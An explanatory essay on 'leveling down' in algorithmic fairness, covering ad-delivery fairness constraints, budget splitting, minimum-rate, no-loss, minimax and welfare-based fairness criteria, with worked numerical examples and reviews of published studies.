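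The Supreme Court held that the difference was unconstitutional because it rested on a stereotype that unmarried fathers take little interest in their children. It ruled that, until Congress chose a uniform rule, the longer requirement in the current law, by then five years, should apply to unmarried mothers too. Because the Court didn't extend the one-year rule to fathers, Morales-Santana didn't get citizenship, even though he had shown that the law was discriminatory. The Court acknowledged that judges usually extend a benefit in such cases, but it thought Congress would have preferred to remove the exception, partly because extending it would have given unmarried parents an advantage over married ones.

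If we count only citizenship, this is leveling down, because the children of some unmarried mothers lose and the children of unmarried fathers gain nothing. But the law no longer treats fathers as less committed parents, so someone who thinks equal standing before the law is a benefit in itself can say that fathers gained something, even if it was of little use to Morales-Santana. In Jackson, by contrast, the withdrawal repeated the insult that had made segregation unjust.

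Neither kind of message fits ad delivery well, because people rarely learn which ads they didn't see. A man who misses a job ad after a fairness adjustment doesn't feel insulted, and a woman who might have cared about equal treatment doesn't know that she got it. This also removes a practical argument for equalizing by withdrawing a benefit, which is that the people who lose it will press for everyone to have it. American mothers who can no longer pass on citizenship after one year can complain to Congress, but people who no longer see an ad don't know they lost it.

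## Constraints on ad volume and on who pays

One way to prevent such unnoticed losses is to forbid the platform from showing the ad less often. Baumann and colleagues reran their simulations of ad delivery, this time requiring the platform both to meet the fairness criterion and to show the ad exactly as many times as it would have without that criterion.

Keeping total impressions fixed rules out leveling down in impressions, because one group can then lose them only if another gains them. When competitive spillovers were large, requiring parity alone cut men's exposure and left women's unchanged, but also fixing the total increased women's exposure while men still lost some.

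The platform bore the cost of fairness, which rose most in the two scenarios with spillovers. When parity is the only constraint, this cost eventually falls as spillovers grow, because the platform can withdraw the ad. If total ad volume is also fixed, the platform can't do this, so the cost keeps rising.

If the total is fixed, closing the gap shifts exposure from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one, because the only common rate that keeps the total unchanged is the average of the two baseline rates, weighted by group size. The advantaged group's rate falls by half the gap if the groups are equally large, but by only a fifth of it if the disadvantaged group is a fifth of the audience.

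A fixed total also rules out leveling up, since showing the ad to more women without showing it to fewer men would raise the total. Imana and colleagues instead suggest a floor for Meta's system, under which an ad should get at least as many impressions with VRS as without it. A floor still allows redistribution, but it also allows leveling up, which is the better outcome.

### What each constraint costs

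The earlier example with evenly spread click probabilities shows how much these protections could cost. A click is worth 1 to the platform, and the alternative to showing the ad is worth 0.2 for a man and 1.8 for a woman. If the platform shows the ad to the most interested fraction r of a group, their average click probability is 1 − r/2, so the gain per member of the group is

r × (1 − r/2 − β).

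At 40%, the average click probability is 0.8. Men contribute 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24 and women contribute 0.4 × (0.8 − 1.8) = −0.40. The platform therefore loses 0.16 for each pair of one man and one woman in the audience.

| Rule | Men / women who see the ad | Gain from men | Gain from women | Net gain per pair | Cost against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% / 0% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | – |
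| Parity alone | 0% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Parity, fixed impressions | 40% / 40% | 0.24 | −0.40 | −0.16 | 0.48 |
| Parity, no loss to either group | 80% / 80% | 0.32 | −0.96 | −0.64 | 0.96 |

Fixing the number of impressions makes parity half as expensive again. Protecting men as well doubles the cost from there.

The last two net gains are negative, so the platform would do better to refuse the ad than to deliver it on these terms. If it is allowed to refuse, the constraint meant to prevent leveling down produces the same 0% and 0% as parity alone. The constraint works here only if the platform must carry the ad or someone else covers the loss. Baumann and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to consider how fairness rules affect the cost and availability of such ads.

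### Who could cover the loss

Baumann and colleagues recommend that the platform cover the cost from its other income, but they note that platforms could pass it on to advertisers unless regulation stops them.

In the example, the platform would do this by charging more per click. At 40% and 40%, the ad gets 0.64 clicks per pair and displaces alternatives worth 0.8. The price per click would have to rise from 1 to 1.25 for the platform to break even, and to 1.75 for it to earn as much as at the baseline. At 80% and 80%, the price would have to rise to 2 for the platform to match its baseline earnings. The advertiser would then pay four times as much as at the baseline, 1.92 per pair instead of 0.48, for twice as many clicks.

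Many landlords and charities couldn't pay that. If the advertiser can't spend more than the original 0.48, users lose out instead because they see the ad less. Showing the ad to one man and one woman displaces alternatives worth 2, so 0.48 pays for showing it to 24% of each group if the platform breaks even. If the platform insists on its original profit, the money pays for only 8% of each group, which raises women's exposure by 8 percentage points and lowers men's by 72.

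Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could share the cost by changing how it scores these ads or how it uses the score to set prices. For instance, Meta could use the raised bid to decide which ad wins but charge the advertiser as if the bid hadn't changed.

Sometimes the advertiser is a public program, and spending more to reach one group leaves less money to reach others. Baumann and colleagues cite research by Koenecke and colleagues on food assistance ads, which cost more to show to Spanish speakers than to English speakers. Spending more on Spanish speakers meant informing fewer people overall. The research still suggests broad public support for putting fairness ahead of efficiency in such cases.

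### When equal exposure pays for itself

The fixed prices in this example may exaggerate the platform's losses. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* models a platform with two advertisers, an employer and a retailer. The platform forbids the employer to treat groups differently and promises to top up its spending on women whenever women see the employer's ad less than men do.

Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women. The employer values showing an ad to anyone at 1, while the retailer values women at 3 and men at a third. The model then gives these results:

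| | No restriction | Equal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ad slots that go to the employer | 75% | 37.5% |
| Women's ad slots that go to the employer | 25% | 37.5% |
| Employer's spending per man and woman | 0.375 | 0.469 |
| Platform's revenue per man and woman | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The platform earns 25% more and never pays the top-up. The retailer knows that outspending the employer on women would only trigger the top-up, so it spreads its money evenly between women and men. This makes men more expensive for the employer, which pays 25% more for 25% fewer impressions.

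The policy therefore redistributes exposure at the expense of men and the employer. In this model, the employer's total exposure is lower than with no restriction whenever the retailer values women more than men. This contradicts INFORMS's headline claim that "everyone benefits". Turner (2026) is more careful in *Digital platforms benefit from enacting fair-advertising policies, says Harbert researcher*, reporting that advertisers may pay more and that the effect on consumers depends on whether the goal is to reach more people in total or more of a particular group.

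Yuan, the lead author, told Turner that one advantage of the approach is that it needs no data, so researchers can use it to analyze policies that no platform has adopted. But without data, the revenue gain is only a prediction about two idealized advertisers, and a platform with thousands of advertisers might not see it. If the prediction is right, a platform could use the extra revenue to cover at least part of the cost of guaranteeing the employer's original number of impressions.

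### Counting people instead of impressions

A platform can meet a floor on impressions by showing the ad repeatedly to the same people. Imana and colleagues recommend calculating variance from reach instead of impressions. In their extreme example, 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times. If half the eligible audience is female, the variance is zero by impressions but 0.49 by reach.

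Measuring variance by reach doesn't prevent leveling down, because variance still depends only on shares. To prevent it, a regulator would also need to set a minimum reach, in principle a separate one for each group, because a minimum for the total would let one group lose reach as long as another gained it.

Any such floor requires an estimate of how many people the ad would have reached without the fairness system. In a simulation, this number is known exactly. On a real platform, the best estimate would come from randomly choosing some ads to run without the system, as Meta did in its own tests. Results for small campaigns vary too much for a reliable comparison ad by ad, so it would make more sense to apply the floor to the average over many ads. The drawback of running ads without the system is that they keep their original skew, which may be unlawful for housing ads.

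Imana and colleagues also propose separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns, so that a platform couldn't comply by correcting only the small ones.

### Splitting the budget

An advertiser can set a budget for each group in advance instead of adjusting bids during a campaign. Imana and colleagues tested this approach, called budget splitting, by running four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and comparing the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used VRS. They reused the six ads from their first experiment and again tested each for race and gender on three audiences, which gave 36 comparisons.

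Budget splitting reached more people than VRS in the vast majority of comparisons, whether the group was Black users, white users, women or men. The same money could usually buy more exposure for every group, so VRS was not the best system available. The higher cost per person under VRS resulted from how Meta built it, and other ways of balancing an audience can avoid at least some of that cost.

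One possible reason is that when a campaign is aimed only at white women, its audience is already identified, so Meta can look for the cheapest available impressions within that group. VRS has to infer from a user's past activity whether a higher bid will help, and wrong inferences raise the cost.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal reach. If it costs $10 to reach 1,000 men and $20 to reach 1,000 women, spending $10 on each group reaches 1,000 men and 500 women. Imana and colleagues point out a similar problem with impressions and don't present an equal split as a complete solution.

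The experiment also doesn't show that every group does better than it would with an ordinary ad. Suppose an ordinary $20 campaign spends $14 reaching 700 people in group A and $6 reaching 300 in group D. If the budget is split equally, A's $10 reaches 500 people at the same price. D also gets $10, but reaching more of its members means winning more expensive auctions. If D's average cost rises from $20 to $30 per 1,000 people, D gains 33 people and A loses 200. At $33.33 or more, D gains nobody, and splitting the budget has leveled down. An advertiser can avoid this by still spending $14 on A and adding money for D, but someone has to provide the extra money.

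### Setting budgets by results

Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020) used an earlier and more elaborate version of budget splitting in *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*. They advertised elections in Durham and Greensboro, North Carolina, in which residents vote on how to spend part of the city's budget. The cities wanted the voters to resemble the adult population, so the goal was demographic balance in votes rather than in ad impressions.

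In Durham, Gelauff and colleagues first targeted people whom Facebook associated with African American culture. African Americans made up 37% of the population but cast only 21% of the resulting votes, so even spending the whole budget on this campaign would have left them underrepresented. A campaign aimed at everyone brought in more African American votes per dollar. When the researchers instead uploaded a list of registered African American voters, African Americans' share of the votes rose to 69%. Splitting a budget by group can fail completely if the platform misidentifies who belongs to the group.

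Even with good lists, equal budgets would have produced very unequal results. In Greensboro, votes per dollar differed more than sixfold between the campaign for African Americans and the one for everyone else on the voter list. Budgets therefore have to reflect the cost per vote in each group.

A separate campaign for every combination of race, age and gender would give the most control, but Gelauff and colleagues found that smaller campaigns cost more per vote and had less predictable results. Very small lists can also compromise privacy. They designed an algorithm that combines groups into a limited number of campaigns and sets a budget for each, then simulated it with 12 groups in Greensboro:

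| Campaigns | Minimum share of votes, relative to population share | Groups that reach it | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 9 of 12 | $43.67 |
| 4 | 100% | 11 of 12 | $34.02 |
| 4 | 70% | 12 of 12 | $25.09 |

The goal here is again a set of shares, so it doesn't prevent leveling down. With $1,000 and four campaigns, the city would get about 40 votes under the 70% standard and 29 under the 100% standard. A stricter standard could therefore leave a group with a fairer share of the votes but fewer votes. (The simulation assumes that the platform divides each campaign's spending between groups in fixed proportions, and it treats estimates from small samples as exact.)

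### People without a demographic label

Voter lists aren't available everywhere, and many advertisers have to rely on a platform's guesses about users' demographics. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and advertisers can't target the unknown group alone. If they split a budget between men and women, the two groups might see the ad equally often, but users labeled unknown stop seeing it. According to Corpus and Koenecke, these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary.

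The campaign for a state agency that helps people start businesses got around this by alternating between two setups for six weeks. Sometimes it ran one campaign for women and another for men plus users whose gender was unknown, and at other times it ran one for men and another for women plus the unknown users. Half the budget went to each gender.

| Men's share of impressions among users with a known gender | Aiming for clicks | Aiming for visits to particular links |
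|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| Campaigns that included unknown users | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| Campaigns for one gender only | 52.2% | 52.6% |

Including unknown users barely changed the skew in the first column, although it moved spending closer to an equal split. Corpus and Koenecke estimate that at the original campaign's scale, about 400 more women would see the ad with unknown users included, compared with over 4,000 more if each campaign targeted only one gender. In the second column, targeting one gender at a time overcorrected and produced a skew towards men.

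Both kinds of split campaign also cost more per impression than the original, and those for a single gender cost the most. The experiment on Meta compared budget splitting only with VRS, not with an unsplit campaign. Splitting may cost less than VRS but still more than leaving the campaign unsplit, so an advertiser with a fixed budget would reach fewer people. But the original campaign ran from April to November 2024 and the split campaigns in January and February 2025, so seasonal changes in ad prices could explain part of the difference in cost.

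Limits on what an advertiser may pay can make the problem worse. Google's advertising grants for nonprofits cap the price of a click at $2. If women's clicks cost more than that and men's cost less, the nonprofit can't reach women no matter how it divides its budget. Corpus and Koenecke recommend removing the cap.

### Where advertisers may not target by group

In the United States, advertisers can't split their budgets by demographic group for housing, job or credit ads, because the platforms don't allow demographic targeting for those ads. The restriction exists because a tool that let one landlord spend more to reach Black families would let another exclude them. A state agency promoting business advice can still split its budget this way.

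Practical limits would remain even if platforms lifted the ban. Most advertisers don't know the demographics of their audience, and the number of campaigns multiplies quickly. With two genders and the four racial groups in the Meta settlement, an advertiser would have to split a $20 budget into eight campaigns of $2.50 each.

Imana and colleagues therefore propose that Meta split budgets on advertisers' behalf. Meta already estimates users' race to measure variance and offers tools that automatically divide an advertiser's budget. Advertisers could also see how much money went to each group, whereas Meta tells no one when VRS changes a bid.

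The main obstacle is that Meta would have to use a person's gender and estimated race to decide which budget pays for showing them a housing ad. VRS avoids this by withholding both from the program that adjusts bids. Baumann and colleagues argue, however, that if VRS achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using them directly. Meta would also need a separate budget for people whose race it can't estimate, or they would not be shown the ad.

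## Constraints that protect each group's level in any system

The constraints proposed for ads mostly protect a total, such as the number of impressions. In medicine and lending, the main concern is usually each group's own level, such as the share of the group's cancers that a hospital detects. Parity sets no minimum for that level, and several proposals add one.

### Minimum rates

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* proposes the minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach a set level m:

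rate_a(f) ≥ m for every group a.

The rate can be whichever matters most in the case, such as the approval rate for loans, recall for cancer screening, or precision when police use face recognition. Lowering the rate of a group already above m does not help meet the constraint, so there is no reason to level down. If the lender in the three-type example must approve at least 65% of each group, it approves 150 more of every 1,000 people in D and leaves A at 80%.

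Mittelstadt and his co-authors compared two measures of fairness on the Adult census data. They gave each group its own adjustable cutoff, which produced many classifiers, and discarded any that was both less accurate and less fair than another. When they measured fairness by the gap in selection rates, the advantaged group's rate kept falling as the gap narrowed. When they measured it by the lower of the two rates, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the other, and then both rose together.

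Accuracy drops sharply when the constraint requires a high level for each group. Over 75% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so a classifier that labels everyone a high earner is right less than 25% of the time.

A second example used the true negative rate. Narrowing the gap tended to lower the advantaged group's rate, while raising the minimum rate lifted the disadvantaged group's rate until the two were nearly equal. Both examples used training data because test data would have made the curves noisier, so they show how the constraint behaves but not how well it holds for new people.

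Mittelstadt and his co-authors also compared standard parity with a minimum that gave women the same selection rate as parity did. Standard parity lowered men's selection rate and accuracy, while the minimum changed neither. Women could therefore gain without men losing, but only if the system can make more favorable decisions in total.

A useless classifier can easily meet a minimum rate. Zietlow and colleagues point out that a classifier can reach 100% recall in every group by answering "yes" for everyone. Answering "no" for everyone gives a 100% true negative rate, and on the Adult data it is also over 75% accurate. A minimum on one of these rates therefore needs a minimum on the other, and sometimes no system can meet both.

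The constraint also leaves a group unprotected above the minimum. A lender that wants to shrink its business could cut A from 80% to 65% and still comply.

### Keeping every group at its baseline

A no-loss constraint replaces the common minimum with a separate one for each group, equal to what the group had at the baseline f₀:

rate_a(f) ≥ rate_a(f₀) for every group a.

On its own, this constraint requires no improvement, because the baseline already satisfies it. Baumann suggests combining it with equality between groups, which prevents leveling down the better-off group. The table compares the options for the group-aware lender, which earns 0.345 per pair of one A and one D applicant at the baseline.

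| Requirement | Approved in A / D | Cost per pair | Share of baseline profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss alone | 80% / 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Parity alone | 50% / 50% | 0.015 | 4% |
| Minimum rate of 65% | 80% / 65% | 0.06 | 17% |
| Parity with a fixed total | 65% / 65% | 0.0675 | 20% |
| Parity with no loss | 80% / 80% | 0.12 | 35% |

Parity costs the lender eight times as much if A's approval rate can't fall. A fixed total, the kind of constraint that Imana and colleagues discuss for ads, costs a little over half as much as no-loss parity. The 65% minimum gives D the same approval rate as the fixed total, but A keeps its 80% and the lender's cost is lower because it doesn't turn away profitable type b applicants.

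Unlike the ad platform in the last section, the lender would still make a profit under no-loss parity. The more serious problem is that about 270 of the 300 additional borrowers in D would default.

No-loss constraints also protect a group's overall level without protecting each of its members. A group-blind lender can approve 80% of each group only by approving two-thirds of both type b and type c applicants, at a cost of 0.195 per pair. A's approval rate stays at its baseline, but for every 1,000 applicants in A, 133 of type b lose their loans to 133 of type c, who are much less likely to repay.

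Outside lending, protecting each group's level can require a larger budget. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) looks for environmental policies that benefit poorer and richer areas more equally. Its fair policy gave low-poverty areas less than a policy that maximized total benefit. Under a no-loss requirement, low-poverty areas had to get at least as much as they did under the maximizing policy. When the maximizing policy had a 20% budget, a fair policy that met this requirement needed at least 30%. When the maximizing policy had 50%, the fair policy needed at least 60%. In the 20% case, the gap between poorer and richer areas also stayed larger than it was without the requirement, despite the extra money.

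### Improving the worst-served group first

Minimax fairness doesn't need a preset level or a baseline. It selects the system h whose worst-served group does best:

minimize, over all available h, the highest r_a(h) of any group a,

where r_a(h) is group a's error. Minimax is never worse for any group than equal error rates. If some system has an error of 30% for every group, the minimax system's highest error is at most 30%, so every group's error is at most 30%.

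For approvals, minimax would have the lender approve everyone, at a cost of 0.28 per pair. A lender can avoid this extreme by weighing fairness against its losses. Valdrighi and colleagues study systems that minimize

(1 − t) × lender's loss + t × unfairness,

where t is between 0 and 1. Unfairness is either the highest rejection rate of any group (the minimax version) or the gap between the rates. Only in the gap version can a larger t lower a group's approval rate.

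In the three-type example, measured per pair, the gap version cuts A to 50% as soon as t passes about 0.05. The minimax version changes nothing until t reaches about 0.29, when D rises to 80%. Above about 0.44, the lender approves everyone. So minimax protects A, but it doesn't help D if the lender gives fairness only a small weight.

Valdrighi and colleagues also ran simulations based on the credit scores of white and Black consumers in the US, assuming that repaying a loan raises a person's score and defaulting lowers it. When the lender's costs came only from the loans it made, small fairness weights were a poor choice because, once scores had changed, some larger weight did at least as well on both the lender's loss and fairness, and better on one of them. The researchers assumed how much scores would change, so the simulations don't show that a real lender would benefit.

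### Why minimax needs a second step

Minimax by itself doesn't rule out leveling down. In the hospital example of Liang and colleagues, if the hospital follows the test, the error is 25% for the first group and 33% for the second. Deliberately misdiagnosing more of the first group raises its error to 33% and leaves the second group's unchanged. The highest error is still 33%, so the two policies are equally good under minimax.

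Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, solve this by considering only Pareto-efficient systems, in which no group's error can fall without another's rising. This requirement, which they call "no unnecessary harm", eliminates the 33/33 option. Unlike a no-loss constraint, it still allows a group to end up worse off than at the baseline if another group gains as a result.

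They tested the method on notes from an intensive care unit, training a neural network to predict which patients would die. They divided patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they actually died.

| Accuracy | All patients | Average of the eight groups | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| Equal sampling from each group | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
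| Minimax with the Pareto step | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| The same, then adjusted towards equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% |

Minimax greatly improved accuracy for the worst-served group but lowered it for patients overall. Much of the change probably comes from predicting death more often, since the ordinary classifier did badly on patients who died. Equal sampling, a much simpler method, achieved most of the improvement.

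Pursuing equality as well (last row) shrank the difference between the best- and worst-served groups from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but the average across groups fell by 6 points and the worst-served group gained nothing. Compared with the minimax system, this looks like leveling down. It is consistent with a proof by Martinez and colleagues that any system with equal errors is at least as bad for every group as theirs.

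The gains can also be small. On the Adult data, minimax with a simple classifier raised accuracy for men, the worse-served group, from 80.5% to 81.0%, but lowered it for women from 92.3% to 91.9%. Results varied by about 0.4 points between runs.

### When there are more than two groups

With three or more groups, the Pareto step can still leave a choice. Suppose three systems have these errors, and no system can get group 1 below 30%:

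| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| Q | 30% | 20% | 20% | 23.3% |
| R | 30% | 30% | 20% | 26.7% |

All three are minimax. The Pareto step removes R, which is worse than Q for group 2 and no better for any group. P and Q remain because P is better for group 3 and Q is better for group 2.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, choose between such systems by repeating the minimax step. They first minimize the highest error, then, among the systems that achieve this, the second-highest, and so on. This selects Q, because its second-highest error is 20% and P's is 25%. The result is always Pareto-efficient, so the method needs no separate Pareto step. However, compared with P, Q lowers group 2's error by 5 points and raises group 3's by 15. Breaking the tie by average error would select P instead.

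The repeated version is also very sensitive to small mistakes, as Diana and colleagues show with an example. One system has errors of 50%, 50% and 0% for three groups, and another has errors of, say, 50.2%, 0% and 50%. A designer can also pick between the two at random for each case. Applied strictly, the rule selects the first system, because any use of the second raises the highest error above 50%.

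If the designer estimates the lowest achievable maximum error as 50.1% instead of 50%, an even mixture of the two systems qualifies, with errors of 50.1%, 25% and 25%. Overestimating by a tenth of a percentage point has raised the third group's error from zero to 25%. Diana and colleagues therefore use an approximate definition that allows for such mistakes. They prove that a system that meets this definition on the training data will very probably meet it on new data too, provided that each group has enough examples.

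These complications mostly concern systems that use one rule for everyone, since a hospital with a separate rule for each group has no conflict to resolve. But the law limits the use of group membership, and Diana and colleagues point out that people can belong to several groups at once and that a small group may benefit from what a model learns from larger ones.

### Welfare functions

Minimax gives no weight to a gain for anyone except the worst-served group until it has done all it can for that group. A welfare function can instead count a gain for any group as an improvement, while giving more weight to gains at lower levels. One example is the square-root measure used earlier for the priority view, which leveling down always lowers:

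W = √(rate_A) + √(rate_D).

If the lender maximizes its profit plus 0.65 × W, with both measured per pair, it approves 80% of A and about 66% of D. The gap falls from 30 points to 14, and A loses nothing. With a weight below about 0.57, the lender does nothing for D. Someone therefore has to decide how much an approval is worth relative to a unit of profit, and no answer is obviously correct.

Economists can sometimes compare outcomes without choosing a particular welfare function, by using a generalized Lorenz curve. The curve shows the running total of welfare as people or groups are added from worst-off to best-off. If one outcome's curve is higher somewhere and never lower, that outcome scores higher on every welfare function that treats groups alike and gives more weight to gains at lower levels.

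In the job ad example, the baseline of 800/500 gives running totals of 500 and 1,300, starting with the lower group. 650/650 is better because its totals are 650 and 1,300, and 500/500 is worse because its totals are 500 and 1,000. The totals for 600/600 are 600 and 1,200, so its curve crosses the baseline's, and the ranking depends on how much extra weight the lower group gets. A Lorenz comparison therefore ranks leveling down as worse than the baseline but leaves undecided some cases of redistribution that lowers the total.

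In 2021, Do and colleagues applied this approach to recommender systems, choosing rankings that maximize a welfare function of this type for both users and item producers. Including users matters because reordering can make the results less useful to them even though it leaves total exposure unchanged.

### Scores that combine the gap and the level

Another option is to keep measuring the gap but add a term for how well the groups are doing. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score of this kind for intersecting groups, such as young Black women, to replace differential fairness, which depends only on the ratio between the best- and worst-served groups' performance. By that ratio, a system with recall of 60% and 50% counts as fairer than one with 95% and 65%, although the second is better for both groups.

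They found that on the CelebA photographs, a method called FairGrad raised the false positive rate from 8% to 14% for the best-served group and from 36% to 39% for the worst-served. Differential fairness still improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34, but this change was well within the variation between runs. Such losses are easy to overlook when there are many groups, because most people belong to neither the best- nor the worst-served group, so overall accuracy may hardly change.

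Their alternative, α-intersectional fairness, is

α × w + (1 − α) × b/w,

where w is the worst-served group's error and b is the best-served group's. Lower scores count as fairer. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend 0.75 when disadvantaged groups have more to lose from errors, 0.25 when the law requires similar outcomes, and otherwise 0.5.

The formula has a serious problem. The ratio b/w *rises* to 1 as the groups become equal, so equality makes the score worse. A worked example in the paper gives the stated result only if the second term uses 1 − b/w instead, but the results tables fit the formula as printed. The two versions give very different verdicts. With α at 0.5 and recall of 90% and 60% at the baseline, the scores are:

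| Recall | As printed | With 1 − b/w |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% (baseline) | 0.325 | 0.575 |
| 60% / 60% (leveling down) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 90% / 90% (leveling up) | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The printed version correctly rates leveling down as worse than the baseline, but it rates leveling up as worse too. The other version ranks leveling up first, but it also rates leveling down above the baseline. Changing α doesn't fix this, because at α = 1 only the worst-served group counts, so leveling down ties with the baseline, and at any lower value leveling down scores higher.

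The same is true of any score that combines the gap with only the worst-served group's level. If the advantaged group loses and the other group's level stays the same, the level term doesn't change and the gap term improves. To penalize this loss, the score has to include the advantaged group's level too. The pluralist's formula from the earlier discussion of equality, total − w × gap, penalizes it as long as w is below 1.

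### Does a no-loss rule protect unfair advantages?

A no-loss constraint guarantees the advantaged group at least what it had before. If that group got its advantage through discrimination, the constraint seems to protect that advantage. It can even block all change, as on the recruitment site with ten places, where women can gain places only if men lose them.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* accepts that leveling down can be justified when it removes an entrenched advantage. One example is U.S. college sports, where prestigious men's programs have historically received far more money than women's. Most colleges couldn't afford to fund every program that generously. The paper quotes the legal scholar Deborah Brake, who argues that the law should therefore allow some leveling down to find a level of funding "that is not based on male privilege".

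The best reply to this objection is to forbid only losses that benefit no one. This Pareto test allows a college to move money from men's football to women's teams, and the recruitment site to move three places from men to women, because in both cases women gain what men lose. It still forbids a hospital from missing more cancers in one group when this doesn't help the other. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject strict no-loss constraints for scarce goods, but it doesn't justify leveling down in diagnosis.

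A harder case is an advantage that nobody should have had, such as a lender ignoring missed payments when the applicant is in A. Ending this might help no one in D, at least at first, but few people would say that A has a right to it. The lender could correct the baseline to what A would have received under the normal checks. But then the baseline is partly a moral judgment, which critics can dispute.

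Leveling down can also be a temporary tactic. When a lawsuit challenged same-sex couples' access to marriage licenses, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing licenses to anyone until the courts had settled the law. Mittelstadt and his co-authors suggest that developers could similarly lower a system's performance for the advantaged group, so that a company can't profit from it until it works for everyone. Refusing to release a medical system would put the same pressure on the company without deliberately giving patients wrong results.

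### Checking whether a loss was necessary

Others can check a constraint only if they know each group's level before and after the designer applies it. Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for the worst-served group, which is harder to manipulate than recall. For rare diseases, accuracy is not very informative, and recall and the false positive rate together are more informative.

The baseline also has to be well tuned. If engineers spend weeks tuning a fairness method and compare it with an ordinary classifier on its default settings, the method can appear to harm nobody just because the baseline is weak. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, affected both accuracy and the gaps between groups. They therefore trained many ordinary classifiers, recorded the best performance that any of them achieved for each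 group, and used the classifier that came closest to the best for both groups as the baseline.

Even a good comparison can be wrong by chance. Validation and test results matched on which groups gained in only 49 of Tan and colleagues' 90 comparisons. A claim that no group lost therefore needs fresh data and an uncertainty interval.

Suppose 200 patients in one group's test data have cancer. The old system detects 180 of them. The new one misses 10 of those 180 but detects 4 patients the old one missed, for a total of 174. A 95% interval for the change in recall runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 1. The loss isn't statistically significant, but the new system may still have lowered the group's recall.

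A better approach is to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, such as 2 points, and require the interval to exclude any larger loss. If the two systems disagree about as often as in this example, the hospital would need at least 670 patients with cancer. If 1% of the group has cancer, that means screening about 67,000 people in that group.

Losses are harder to detect in small groups. The smallest group in the intensive care data contained 0.4% of the patients. Maheshwari and colleagues estimated error rates by redrawing their data 1,000 times with replacement, a standard way to measure uncertainty, but they acknowledge that their measure still needs a minimum number of examples from each group. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With eight groups and a 5% chance of error in each test, there is about a one in three chance that at least one group will appear to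 have lost when none did.

If a group did lose, the remaining question is whether another group's gain required it. To find out, the designer can hold D at its new level and look for the system that is best for A:

maximize rate_A(f), subject to rate_D(f) ≥ D's new rate and cost(f) ≤ the new system's cost.

Suppose the lender adopts parity with a fixed total, so that it approves 65% of each group. By the test, A's whole loss was unnecessary, because the lender could approve 80% of A and 65% of D at lower cost. For a trained classifier, the designer can look for such alternatives by training several versions that weight each group's errors differently, as Martinez and colleagues do to find efficient systems. A better version proves that the loss was unnecessary, but a failed search is weaker evidence that it was necessary, because the designer may not have tried the right version.

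Whether a group's loss is necessary also depends on which limits the designer treats as fixed. If the lender has 1,000 applicants from each group and money for only 1,300 loans in total, approving 65% of D leaves enough for only 65% of A, so A's loss was necessary. A company that defends a loss this way should have to show that the limit is real.
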